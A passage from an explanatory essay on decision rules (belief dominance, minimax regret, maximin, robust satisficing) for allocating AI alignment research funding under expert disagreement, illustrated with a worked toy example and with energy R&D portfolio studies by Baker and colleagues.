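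Two other portfolios jointly beat (0, 4, 0). Portfolio (1, 3, 0) removes 3.73, 12.39 and 1.73 points under Easy, Middle and Hard, so it is better than (0, 4, 0) under Easy and Middle and slightly worse under Hard. Portfolio (0, 1, 3) removes 1.00, 9.46 and 6.20, so it is much better under Hard. If the funder chose between them at random, with a 90% chance of (1, 3, 0) and a 10% chance of (0, 1, 3), the expected reductions would be 3.46, 12.10 and 2.18, which are higher than those of (0, 4, 0) under every worldview. Therefore, whatever weights the funder gives the worldviews, at least one of the two portfolios beats (0, 4, 0).

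Statisticians who work with sets of probabilities call an option "E-admissible" if it is the best choice under some mixture of beliefs. Their term "maximal" means nearly the same as surviving the dominance test. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain both terms with a committee of experts. An option is maximal if, for each rival, some expert thinks the option is at least as good, and this can be a different expert for each rival. It is E-admissible if a single expert thinks it is at least as good as all its rivals.

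The two standards select the same options if the decision maker can choose at random. The same is true if money is finely divisible and returns diminish, because an intermediate portfolio would do at least as well as a random choice between the two rivals. The standards are most likely to differ when projects are indivisible or have thresholds, as is true of some alignment research.

Baker and colleagues would keep a portfolio like (0, 4, 0), because a portfolio that is never best may still be close to the best under many weights and have advantages that the model leaves out. The lottery is a good argument for dropping it if the funder cares only about the probability of catastrophe, although few boards would want to tell their donors that they had chosen a portfolio at random.

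The threshold has a larger effect on the core. Portfolio (1, 0, 3) now survives too, and it spends nothing on B, so no investment is core any longer. The core in the original example therefore depended on diminishing returns as well as on the experts' beliefs.

### Who gets onto the list

The definition does not weight beliefs by their credibility. A belief that the funder considers 1% likely can keep a portfolio from being eliminated as easily as one the funder considers 60% likely.

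The funder might add a fourth worldview, held by pessimists who think that training and oversight research make unsafe systems more useful and harder to recognise. Under this view, a portfolio removes 3√c − 2√a − 3√b points of risk, so work on A and B increases the risk. The best portfolio is (0, 0, 4), which removes 6 points. It therefore survives, and since it contains no B, the core is empty. Adding this one extreme view leaves the funder with almost no guidance, because 14 of the 15 portfolios now survive. The only one eliminated is (0, 4, 0), which (1, 2, 1) still beats under all four worldviews.

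A funder could keep such a view off the list, but that requires judging its credibility, which the method was supposed to avoid. This judgement is also cruder than a weight, because a view either has no influence or can block any claim that one portfolio dominates another. Some credibility threshold seems unavoidable, and it would be better for the funder to state it before seeing which agendas it would protect.

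Small errors in the estimates can cause similar trouble. Under Hard, (1, 1, 2) removes 5.24 points and (1, 0, 3) removes 5.20. If the experts had put the figure for (1, 0, 3) just 0.05 higher, it would have survived and emptied the core, even though (1, 1, 2) removes over 5 points more under Middle. Real estimates of alignment research are far less precise than that. In the 2017 version of the energy study, one portfolio survived because it was $1 billion cheaper than a rival under one belief, out of a total cost of about $21 trillion. Under another belief, the rival was over $1.5 trillion cheaper.

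The result also depends on whether an "expert" is a person, a team or a school of thought. Baker and colleagues averaged the experts within each of three research teams and treated each team as one belief, because the teams had questioned their experts in different ways. This was practical, but it hides disagreement within a team. Suppose one team in the worked example averages Easy and Middle, and another averages Middle and Hard. Only (1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 1) remain, and the core grows to two units of B. The funder would see much more agreement than the individual researchers expressed.

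The number of experts who hold a view matters less under belief dominance than in pooling. Ten experts with identical beliefs have no more influence than one, so a large school of thought cannot outvote a small one, and listing the same worldview twice has no effect.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can support the same decision for reasons that cannot all be true. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objected to treating such agreement as binding on society. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose each thinks it has a 90% chance of victory, and values victory at 10, defeat at −15 and peace at 0. Each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 from war. If they averaged their beliefs, each would put its chance of victory at 50% and expect −2.5, so both would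 prefer peace.

The unanimity in this example is spurious because the two sides differ in what they want as well as in what they believe. Belief dominance scores every portfolio by one set of values, so averaging the beliefs cannot reverse a ranking that holds under each of them. This is why Danan and colleagues restrict their principle to options over which people have the same tastes.

The objection does apply when co-funders have different aims. One donor might want AI development to slow down and think oversight research will slow it, while another wants it to speed up and thinks the same research will speed it up. Both would support the grant, but if they averaged their beliefs, both might see no reason to fund it. In 1987, Weber proposed a broader test that lets values vary along with beliefs. Baker and colleagues decided against it, partly because it could rule out so few portfolios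 that it would give little guidance.

Even experts with the same aim can agree on a conclusion that their combined evidence would contradict. Suppose agenda X removes 3 points more risk than agenda Y, except when models are deceptive and progress is also fast, in which case it removes 1 point less. One expert has found that models are deceptive and gives fast progress a 50% chance, so she expects X to do better by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. Another has found that progress is fast and gives deception a 50% chance, so he also favours X by 1 point. If both findings are right and the experts share them, they will know that Y is better.

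No average of the two original beliefs would have shown this, because the combined evidence leads to a belief outside the range of those averages. The guarantee about core investments therefore holds when learning rules out beliefs on the list, but not for every kind of learning. Before relying on agreement between experts, a funder should have them exchange evidence and then score the portfolios again.

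### Bringing back some of the weights

A funder who cannot defend exact weights may still be able to defend limits on them. *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues, 2018) presents a portfolio model for decisions in which the scenario probabilities are only partly known. The same idea works for worldviews. Suppose everyone accepts that Easy, Middle and Hard each deserve at least 20% of the weight. The funder then rules out a portfolio if another does at least as well under every weighting within these limits and better under at least one.

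This reduces the nine remaining portfolios to three: (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 2). All three include at least one unit of B and one of theory, so half of the budget is now core. The result is also less sensitive to small errors. Before, a change of 0.05 points could have kept portfolio (1, 0, 3) from being eliminated. Now it falls at least 1.2 points short of (1, 2, 1) under every permitted weighting.

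Limits on the weights also deal with the extreme view. If the pessimists' worldview gets at most 10% of the weight and the other three still get at least 20% each, four portfolios remain: the same three and (0, 1, 3). The first units of B and theory are both still core. The drawbacks are that the funder must defend the 10% and 20% limits, and that rescaling a worldview's estimates can change the result again. But people who could never agree on exact weights may well agree on limits like these.

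The funder can also rank the surviving portfolios under every possible weighting. Baker and colleagues did this for their energy portfolios, using about 5,150 combinations of weights in steps of one percentage point. In the worked example, (1, 2, 1) is the best choice in about 57% of all possible weightings, and no other portfolio is best in more than 10%. The best portfolio includes the first unit of theory in 90% of weightings, the first unit of training in 81% and the second unit of B in 75%. These figures are much more useful to the funder than the label "borderline", which covers all three units and also a third unit of training that is in the best portfolio in only 3% of weightings.

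The percentages are not probabilities that a portfolio is right. Counting every weighting equally is itself a choice, and the average of all those weightings is one third for each worldview, the same weights used at the start of pooling. Tripling the estimates under Hard would shift the percentages towards theory, though the same nine portfolios would survive. The ranking is most useful for checking how much a funder's choice depends on the disputed weights.

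## Minimax regret and other cautious rules

Belief dominance leaves nine portfolios in the worked example, and a funder who declines to weight the worldviews still has to choose one. Cautious rules compare portfolios by how badly each could turn out, but they differ in how they define a bad result.

### Regret

The regret of a portfolio under some belief is the gap between its expected value and that of the best portfolio available under the same belief:

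R(x, f) = max V(x′, f) − V(x, f)

Here the maximum runs over every available portfolio x′. Minimax regret picks the portfolio whose largest regret over all the beliefs in Φ is smallest.

In the worked example, the best available results are 4.46 points under Easy, 12.49 under Middle and 6.20 under Hard. Subtracting each portfolio's results from these gives its regrets. The last column shows the portfolio's worst result, which a different rule uses.

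| Portfolio | Regret, Easy | Regret, Middle | Regret, Hard | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 3.02 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 1.00 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.22 | 1.17 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.64 | 1.66 | 2.20 | 2.20 | **3.83** |
| (1, 3, 0) | 0.73 | 0.09 | 4.46 | 4.46 | 1.73 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 3.41 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.46 | 1.66 | 0.95 | **1.66** | 3.00 |
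| (0, 3, 1) | 2.73 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 2.73 | 1.73 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 3.05 | 1.17 | 0.54 | 3.05 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 3.46 | 3.02 | 0.00 | 3.46 | 1.00 |

Minimax regret picks (1, 1, 2), which is never more than 1.66 points short of the best portfolio. Portfolio (1, 2, 1), the choice under equal weights, is a close second at 1.78. A funder who adopted the best portfolio under Easy could fall 5.20 points short, or 3.46 with the best portfolio under Hard.

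Leonard Savage, whose theorem supports maximising expected utility, also proposed minimax regret, in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls regret "loss" because "regret" sounded too emotional, and gives much of the credit for the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the basic version, a single person does not know which state of the world is true. Savage then adapts the rule to a group whose members share the same values but hold different probabilities, as a jury is supposed to. For each possible act, each member uses their own probabilities to work out how much the group would expect to lose by taking it instead of the act that member thinks best. The group then takes the act whose largest expected loss, across members, is smallest.

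A funder needs that version. Savage's practical defence of it is that any alternative would require some member of the group to accept a loss at least as large as the largest loss under the rule. The defence works best when that loss is small. In the example it is only moderately small, since believers in Easy would see the funder give up 1.46 of a possible 4.46 points, about a third.

Evidence can shrink these losses even if nobody changes their mind. Savage imagines Peter, who is sure that 55% of an electorate voted for a measure, and Paul, who is sure that 55% voted against. They must place one joint bet on the result. If they agree to bet with the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that the sample will mislead them. Two groups of alignment researchers could likewise agree to let a future experiment decide a grant, provided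 each expects the result to support its view. But Savage points out that once the sample is in, either Peter or Paul will want to break the contract.

### Maximin

Maximin chooses the portfolio whose worst expected result is highest, without measuring that result against what other portfolios could have achieved. In the example, it chooses (2, 1, 1), whose worst expected result is 3.83 points.

Compared with (1, 2, 1), this portfolio removes 0.41 more points under Easy, but 0.41 fewer under Hard and 1.66 fewer under Middle. Maximin ranks it higher because (1, 2, 1) does worst under Easy. Results under Middle don't affect the maximin ranking, since all nine portfolios do better there than under the other two worldviews. They do affect minimax regret, because a poor choice of portfolio can remove far fewer points under Middle than the best one would.

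Savage considered maximin untenable and illustrated why with a person whose ladder may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit either way. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Under maximin, the person throws the ladder away whatever a test shows, because an imperfect test leaves some chance of the larger loss. Minimax regret gives a more sensible answer. Regret is how much worse the person does than with the best choice, which is 2 units for replacing a sound ladder and 9 for using a defective one. A person who follows a test that is right 95% of the time therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

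Maximin's choice also depends on whether the funder measures the risk removed or the risk that remains. Suppose the risk of catastrophe before any funding is 5% under Easy, 30% under Middle and 80% under Hard. If the funder measures the risk that remains, Hard is always the worst case, so maximin selects the portfolio that does best under Hard, (0, 1, 3), regardless of the results under Easy and Middle. Regret is the same on either measure because the starting risk cancels out when one portfolio's result is subtracted from another's.

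A worldview in which nothing helps much can determine maximin's choice by itself, even when the funder counts only the risk removed. Suppose some experts agree with Hard about which research is useful but think it would achieve a tenth as much. Under their worldview, the best portfolio removes 0.62 points, while under every other worldview each of the nine portfolios removes at least 1 point. Maximin's choice therefore depends only on the new worldview and moves from (2, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 3). This gains 0.22 points under the new worldview and loses 2.83 under Easy, but the loss doesn't affect the choice. Minimax regret still selects (1, 1, 2), which is only 0.10 points short of the best portfolio under the new worldview.

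One response is to leave such a worldview out. Puppe and Schlag (2006) studied the axioms from which theorists derive maximin, and found that they are consistent with ignoring states whose payoffs are always lower than those in all the others. The axioms therefore permit a funder to drop the most pessimistic worldview, but they give no reason to do so, and a funder would want a reason before ignoring people who may be right.

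### Hedging without diminishing returns

In the worked example, any funder has a reason to spread money, because later units of money achieve less than earlier ones. A funder who uses minimax regret spreads money even when returns are constant.

Suppose there are two agendas and two worldviews. If worldview 1 is right, spending the whole budget on agenda 1 removes P points more than spending it all on agenda 2. If worldview 2 is right, agenda 2 is better by Q points. The funder gives agenda 1 a share s of the budget. Under worldview 1, the mistake is the money that went to agenda 2, so the regret is (1 − s)P. Under worldview 2, it is sQ. Raising s lowers the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

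(1 − s)P = sQ, which gives s = P / (P + Q)

Both regrets are then PQ / (P + Q).

For example, suppose agenda 1 is oversight, which removes 8 points under worldview 1 and 1 point under worldview 2. Agenda 2 is theory, which removes 2 points under worldview 1 and 4 under worldview 2. Then P = 6 and Q = 3, so oversight gets two thirds of the money. This split removes 6 points under worldview 1 and 2 points under worldview 2, which is 2 points short of the best result under each. Putting everything into oversight would fall 3 points short under worldview 2, and putting everything into theory would fall 6 points short under worldview 1.

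A funder who pooled the beliefs would have no reason to split the money, except at an exact tie. Oversight would get all of it if worldview 1 had a probability above one third, and theory would get all of it if the probability were lower. Under maximin, oversight would get only two ninths of the money, which guarantees 3.33 points under both worldviews.

Savage's book uses the same formula to set the probabilities with which a person chooses at random between two acts. The economist Charles Manski uses it to divide a population between two treatments. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) reports from earlier work that the result holds for any number of possible states, where P and Q are each treatment's largest advantage over the other in any state. The planner uses both treatments whenever each might be the better one.

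Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the appeal of diversifying with an invented disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either policy.

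Alignment funding lacks that guarantee, because a global catastrophe can't be averted for only part of the world. In the example with two agendas, the split secures a moderate reduction in the probability of catastrophe, but the catastrophe will still either happen or not. Manski acknowledges a similar limit in climate policy, where a government can apply different rules to different households but all of them share one atmosphere. A funder who is willing to put probabilities on the worldviews therefore gains nothing from this kind of hedging, which is meant for funders who think they have no defensible probabilities.

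Hedging can also produce evidence. In another of Manski's examples, students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. Under a new summer programme, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The programme could therefore raise the average by up to 1.3 grades or lower it by up to 2.7, so minimax regret assigns it 1.3 / 4 = 32.5% of the students. After a year, 90% of those students have completed a grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9, and the next group's share rises to 40%. In later years the share rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the programme's average turns out to be 3.1. A funder could similarly start a new alignment agenda with a modest share and revise it as results come in. The method would work more slowly for alignment, because early results on today's models may not narrow the range for the systems that matter.

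### Rules between the extremes

Alpha-maxmin mixes caution with optimism. It scores each portfolio by

α × (worst expected result) + (1 − α) × (best expected result)

With α = 1 this is maximin, and with α = 0 the funder looks only at the best case. In the worked example, the rule picks (2, 1, 1) if α is above 0.8 and (1, 2, 1) if it is below. *Robust Energy Technology Policy* (Baker, 2018) shows that the energy portfolio the rule recommends also changes several times as α varies. Nobody has a good way to set α. The rule also uses only two worldviews for each portfolio. For (1, 2, 1), these are Easy and Middle, so a small change in its result under Hard would not affect its score.

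Smooth ambiguity aversion uses every worldview, whereas maximin relies on a single one. Baker and colleagues list it among the alternatives to expected utility and credit it to a 2005 paper by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. The funder gives each worldview a weight, as in pooling, but applies a curve to the expected values before averaging them. The curve flattens as results improve, so an extra point counts for more under a worldview where the portfolio does badly. With equal weights and a square-root curve, the choice in the worked example is still (1, 2, 1). A curve that flattens much faster, −1/V², changes it to (2, 1, 1), which is also maximin's choice. The drawback is that the funder has to defend both the weights and the curve.

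### Robust satisficing

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a form of satisficing that analysts at RAND developed for long-term policy, where nobody can defend precise probabilities. In the version closest to the alignment problem, the funder sets a standard and picks the portfolio that meets it under the largest share of plausible beliefs.

If the standard is 3.5 points of risk removed, only (2, 1, 1) meets it under all three worldviews. If the standard is 5 points, no portfolio meets it under Easy, and three of the nine tie for best by meeting it under Middle and Hard. Those three do not include (2, 1, 1).

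Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing beliefs to voters. A rule that picks whatever is best under the most beliefs works like an election in which each voter names one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone divides the mixture into two versions and its supporters split evenly, the tax wins with 40%. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so supporters of the mixture can back both versions. Vote splitting can also affect research funding, because anyone can divide an agenda into several slightly different proposals.

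The protection depends on a fixed standard. RAND's analysts usually count a policy as satisfactory if its regret is small, but then a new option can change which policies qualify. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute threshold, particularly for global catastrophes. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable, leaving no better choice to regret.

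An absolute threshold is awkward for alignment, though, because it can leave Hard with no influence on the choice. Suppose the funder accepts a remaining risk of up to 20%, and the starting risks are again 5%, 30% and 80%. No portfolio gets the risk under Hard below 73%, so every portfolio fails the threshold there, and the choice depends only on the other two cases. Under maximin, applied to the same remaining risks, the choice depended only on Hard. Regret avoids both extremes because it compares each portfolio only with what was achievable.

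Counting beliefs may also bring probabilities back in. Saying that a portfolio is acceptable under "most" beliefs requires a measure of how much each belief counts, which looks like a set of weights. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that if evidence is too thin to support any single probability, the beliefs on the list are not rival candidates for the correct one, so a measure over them is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and it does not suit alignment well, because Easy, Middle and Hard are rival accounts of how AI works and at most one of them is right. Counting each as one vote is therefore hard to distinguish from giving each a third of the weight.

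### An option nobody chooses

Adding an option can change which portfolio minimax regret selects, even if the rule would never select the new option. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would remove 13 points under Middle and nothing under Easy or Hard. Its largest regret is 6.20, so a funder using minimax regret would reject it. But it raises the best available result under Middle from 12.49 to 13, which raises the regret of (1, 1, 2) there from 1.66 to 2.17. The largest regret of (1, 2, 1) is still 1.78, under Hard, so the funder switches from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 1). The choices under equal-weight pooling and maximin would not change.

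Savage discusses this objection, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff, and compares the behaviour to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". This would be absurd from someone who claimed to know which bird was best. Savage replies that minimax regret is meant only as a rule of thumb for when people cannot say which act is best. The behaviour also looks more natural in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose is available.

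The comparison fits the example because believers in Middle have learned that they are giving up more than they thought, which strengthens their claim on the compromise. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this sensitivity to unchosen options as the sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that no single set of probabilities captures. Mogensen and Thorstad are more critical. They note that RAND's analysts justify using regret by the wish not to look foolish in hindsight beside the available alternatives, but think it matters much more that irrelevant options not affect the choice.

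The practical danger for a funder is manipulation. A supporter of oversight research could win another unit of money for that research by submitting an extravagant proposal that was bound to lose. Only a proposal that would beat every other option under some worldview can have this effect, so the funder should check whether anyone could carry out such a proposal. The funder should also settle the list of options before calculating any regrets.

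### Comparing regrets across worldviews

Minimax regret needs a common scale as much as pooling does, because it compares a shortfall under one worldview with a shortfall under another. Savage accepted that people can rarely put accurate numbers on the value of every outcome, but noted that this difficulty disappears in some situations, such as when there are only two possible outcomes and the better can count as 1 and the worse as 0. Alignment funding fits this case as long as everyone aims to avoid the same catastrophe. If one worldview also values the future at stake ten times as highly as the others do, its regrets grow tenfold, and the rule provides no basis for deciding whether they should.

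Even on a common scale, a small change in the estimates can change the choice in the example. If the experts behind Hard lowered all their estimates by 8%, the largest regret of (1, 2, 1) would fall to 1.64 and the rule would choose it over (1, 1, 2). Tripling their estimates would not change the choice, but quadrupling them would change it to (0, 2, 2). Experts therefore still have some reason to exaggerate, as Savage warned.

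Some analysts instead measure regret as a fraction of the best available result. By that measure (1, 2, 1) is the best choice, because it never loses more than 29% of that result, while (1, 1, 2) loses 33% under Easy. But this measure counts losing a third of Easy's 4.46 points the same as losing a third of Middle's 12.49, and a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should care about how many points are lost.

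A worldview with high stakes can also change the result, however few people believe it. The pessimists from the discussion of belief dominance, for example, think that training and oversight research increase the risk. They estimate that (1, 1, 2) would increase it by 0.76 points and that spending everything on theory would reduce it by 6, so the regret of (1, 1, 2) is 6.76. When their worldview is included, minimax regret picks (0, 1, 3), whose largest regret is 3.80. The rule gives training no funding whether the funder thinks the pessimists have a 1% or a 60% chance of being right.

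Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or nearly all do. He proposed that whoever applies the rule should leave out opinions that others in the field would consider absurd. That would exclude superstition but not the pessimists' view, which serious researchers hold.

Halpern and Leung (2013) propose a more flexible remedy in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. They give each belief a weight and multiply its regrets by that weight before looking for the largest. In the example, the choice returns to (1, 1, 2) if the pessimists' view gets less than about 45% of the weight given to each of the other views. The funder again has to judge how credible the views are, but only roughly, because any weight below that level leads to the same grants.

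Leaving weights out does not make the choice neutral, either. If Easy and Hard are equally likely, (1, 1, 2) has the highest average result only when Middle has a probability below about 11%. Few funders would defend so low a probability that alignment is moderately hard. With equal weights, choosing (1, 1, 2) over (1, 2, 1) lowers the average result by 0.41 points and reduces the largest regret by only 0.12 points.

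Savage describes the same fault in a statistical problem. The ordinary estimate of how often a coin lands heads is the share of heads in the sample. With a very large sample, the minimax estimate's largest expected error is only 0.64% smaller than the ordinary estimate's, and its expected error is larger unless the coin is within about four percentage points of fair. Savage accepted this as a valid objection and concluded that the minimax rule is at best a rule of thumb. In the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

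A funder can still use the table of regrets without following the minimax regret rule. The table shows that only (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) keep the shortfall below 2 points under every worldview. Much of the gap between those two arises because the example divides the money into large units. If the funder could split the budget freely, minimax regret would give about 0.9 units to training, 1.6 to oversight and interpretability, and 1.5 to theory.

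## Energy research portfolios tested against disagreeing experts

An invented example can show how the rules differ, but not how they behave on real estimates. Analysts have applied belief dominance and competing rules to experts' conflicting estimates of what more public research on clean energy would achieve.

Baker and colleagues considered how governments should fund research on five technologies if the world is to limit warming to about 2°C. The technologies are solar panels, nuclear fission, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass (bioelectricity), and carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. Each can get low, medium or high funding, which gives 243 portfolios. High funding is $178 million a year for nuclear and $168 million for CCS, but only $33 million for solar, $20 million for biofuels and $17 million for bioelectricity.

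### From expert opinion to expected cost

The beliefs come from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists to put probabilities on uncertain quantities. Teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM) in Italy ran separate elicitations and published them between 2008 and 2014. The teams asked experts how costly and efficient each technology would become at different levels of research spending.

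A portfolio decision needs estimates of how much spending would change results, though these can be very uncertain. Diaz Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, found that experts on average expected a doubling of public spending to cut the cost of nuclear power by 8%. The gap between the experts' high and low estimates (the 90th and 10th percentiles) averaged 58% of their median estimate. Experts from industry expected costs 32% higher than academics did.

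Baker and colleagues used GCAM, a computer model of the world's energy, economy, land use and climate, to estimate how technology costs affect the cost of meeting the climate target. They drew 1,000 random combinations of technology costs and efficiencies and used GCAM to calculate the cost of meeting the target in each. They then reweighted the same 1,000 results for each portfolio and team. If a team's experts thought high funding made cheap solar power twice as likely, the runs with cheap solar counted twice as much in that team's estimate for a portfolio with high solar funding.

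A portfolio's score is the expected cost of cutting emissions plus four times its research spending, because a dollar of research may cost society more than a dollar. Research is still a very small part of the total. The most expensive portfolio on the final list spends $398 million a year for 20 years, or about $24 billion after discounting and multiplying by four, while total costs range from $15 trillion to $25 trillion.

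### Thirteen portfolios, or ten

Baker and colleagues list 13 of the 243 portfolios as non-dominated. The table shows each one's regret under each team's belief, in billions of dollars, calculated from the costs in the paper's accepted manuscript. All 13 give high funding to bioelectricity, so the table has no column for it.

| Portfolio | Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | CCS | Research ($m a year) | Regret, Harvard | Regret, FEEM | Regret, UMass | Largest regret |
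|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 47 | 1,346 | 2,695 | 0 | 2,695 |
| 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 59 | 481 | 1,687 | 71 | 1,687 |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | 61 | 334 | 1,632 | 386 | 1,632 |
| 4 | Low | Medium | High | Medium | 75 | 329 | 1,441 | 578 | 1,441 |
| 5 | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | 78 | 188 | 1,416 | 1,020 | **1,416** |
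| 6 | Low | High | Medium | Low | 206 | 1,419 | 2,721 | 11 | 2,721 |
| 7 | Low | High | Low | Medium | 215 | 92 | 1,560 | 4,887 | 4,887 |
| 8 | Low | High | Medium | Medium | 218 | 604 | 1,778 | 159 | 1,778 |
| 9 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | 220 | 416 | 1,801 | 367 | 1,801 |
| 10 | Low | High | High | Medium | 234 | 445 | 1,580 | 367 | 1,580 |
| 11 | Medium | High | High | Medium | 237 | 263 | 1,598 | 671 | 1,598 |
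| 12 | High | Medium | Low | High | 239 | 0 | 0 | 4,861 | 4,861 |
| 13 | High | High | Low | High | 398 | 256 | 154 | 4,182 | 4,182 |

High funding for bioelectricity is therefore core. Low funding for nuclear is exterior, since every portfolio on the list gives nuclear at least medium funding. Solar, biofuels and CCS could each still receive any of the three funding levels. These two results alone would leave 54 of the 243 portfolios, so most of the narrowing comes from comparing whole portfolios.

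On the printed costs, however, three of the 13 portfolios should not be on the list, because under every team's belief portfolio 6 costs more than portfolio 1, 7 costs more than 12, and 8 costs more than 2. A fourth belief in the 2017 working paper by Baker and colleagues may explain why they were included. It pooled the three teams' distributions, and under it portfolios 6, 7 and 8 were cheaper than 1, 12 and 2 by $157 billion, $1 billion and $74 billion, respectively. The later manuscript drops the pooled belief but keeps all 13 portfolios, and the table's caption still mentions "four sets of beliefs". A 2022 set of slides by Baker, *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, lists only the other ten.

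The correction leaves the core unchanged, because all ten portfolios have high bioelectricity and at least medium nuclear funding. But it affects some of the other advice. The working paper suggests that a decision maker who wants a single recommendation could choose the most common funding level for each technology. Among the 13 portfolios, this produces portfolio 8, which portfolio 2 dominates. High nuclear funding appears in seven of the 13 portfolios but only four of the ten.

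The method of pooling the teams' beliefs can also change which portfolio has the lowest expected cost. In a simple average with equal weights, portfolio 2 is the cheapest, at $20,484 billion. The working paper's analysts smoothed the pooled distribution after combining the teams, so it was no longer a simple average. Under the smoothed distribution, portfolio 2's expected cost is $20,912 billion, and the cheapest is portfolio 10, which spends four times as much on research.

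### What each rule would choose

The rules for choosing a single portfolio give different results here too. Pooling with equal weights selects portfolio 2, minimax regret selects portfolio 5, and maximin selects portfolio 12.

Portfolio 12 is the best choice under both the Harvard and FEEM beliefs, so a majority vote of the teams would choose it. But under the UMass belief it costs $4,861 billion more than the best portfolio. This doesn't affect the maximin choice, which depends only on FEEM's estimates because every portfolio on the list costs the most under the FEEM belief. The same weakness lets a single pessimistic worldview control the choice in the alignment example.

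The largest regret is $1,416 billion for portfolio 5 and $1,441 billion for portfolio 4. The two portfolios differ only in solar research, which gets $2.3 million a year more in portfolio 5. With equal weights, choosing portfolio 5 over portfolio 4 raises the average cost by $92 billion and lowers the largest regret by only $25 billion. A funder with even a rough idea of the weights might well prefer portfolio 4.

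Both of these portfolios give high funding to biofuels, although no team's best portfolio does. The best portfolio gives biofuels low funding under the Harvard and FEEM beliefs and medium funding under the UMass belief. Baker and colleagues found that the best portfolio includes high biofuels funding for only 16% of the possible weightings, but at least one of the top three portfolios does for 79%. Asking each group of experts for its favourite portfolio would not have revealed this compromise.

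Pooling does not require precise weights here. If UMass gets some of the weight and Harvard and FEEM split the rest equally, portfolio 12 has the lowest average cost when UMass's weight is below about 17%, portfolio 4 from there to 28%, and portfolio 2 from 28% to about 93%. People who disagree widely about how much to trust UMass could therefore still agree on portfolio 2.

### Errors larger than the margins

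Some of the costs behind these comparisons look doubtful. Six pairs of portfolios in the table, such as 2 and 8, differ only in whether nuclear research gets medium or high funding. The extra research costs society about $9.5 billion after discounting and multiplying by four. Yet under the Harvard and FEEM beliefs, high funding raises the total cost in all six pairs, by $26 billion to $256 billion. Taken literally, this means more nuclear research would make the climate target harder to reach. Errors in the sampling, or in fitting distributions to the experts' answers, seem a more likely explanation.

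Portfolios 7 and 8 differ only in biofuels research, which gets $1.4 million a year in portfolio 7 and $3.7 million in portfolio 8. The extra $2.3 million a year lowers the total cost by $4.7 trillion under the UMass belief but raises it by $512 billion under the Harvard belief.

Baker and colleagues report that their sampling passed its checks, except possibly for biofuels and CCS efficiency under the UMass and pooled distributions. Reusing one set of model runs works badly when a team considers only a few of them likely, because those few then determine the result. The very large regrets of portfolios 7, 12 and 13 under the UMass distribution may therefore be much less reliable than the rest of the table, since these are the only portfolios with low biofuels funding.

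This matters because those regrets are the main argument against portfolios 12 and 13. If the UMass penalty for low biofuels funding were only a third as large, portfolio 13 would have a lower average cost than portfolio 2 and a smaller maximum regret than portfolio 5. The $25 billion difference between portfolios 4 and 5 is far too small, given the likely errors, to justify choosing one over the other.

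### Adding disagreement between models

All these results depend on GCAM, which the 2017 working paper describes as more favourable to nuclear power than most similar models. A different model could rank the portfolios differently even with the same experts.

Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023) partly tested this in *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*. They kept GCAM for the energy system and added three models of the economic harm from climate change (DICE, FUND and PAGE). Pairing each harm model with each of the three elicitations gave nine beliefs.

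They ran the analysis for three climate policies:

| Policy | Non-dominated portfolios, out of 243 |
|---|---|
| Carbon tax of $125 a tonne | 16 |
| Carbon tax of $50 a tonne | 37 |
| No climate policy | 56 |

Both taxes rise by 3% a year from 2025. A high tax limits warming, so the three damage models give closer estimates of the harm. With no policy, warming continues and the estimates diverge, so fewer portfolios can be ruled out. To judge how much expert disagreement matters, a funder therefore has to consider what everyone else does about the problem as well as the experts' opinions.

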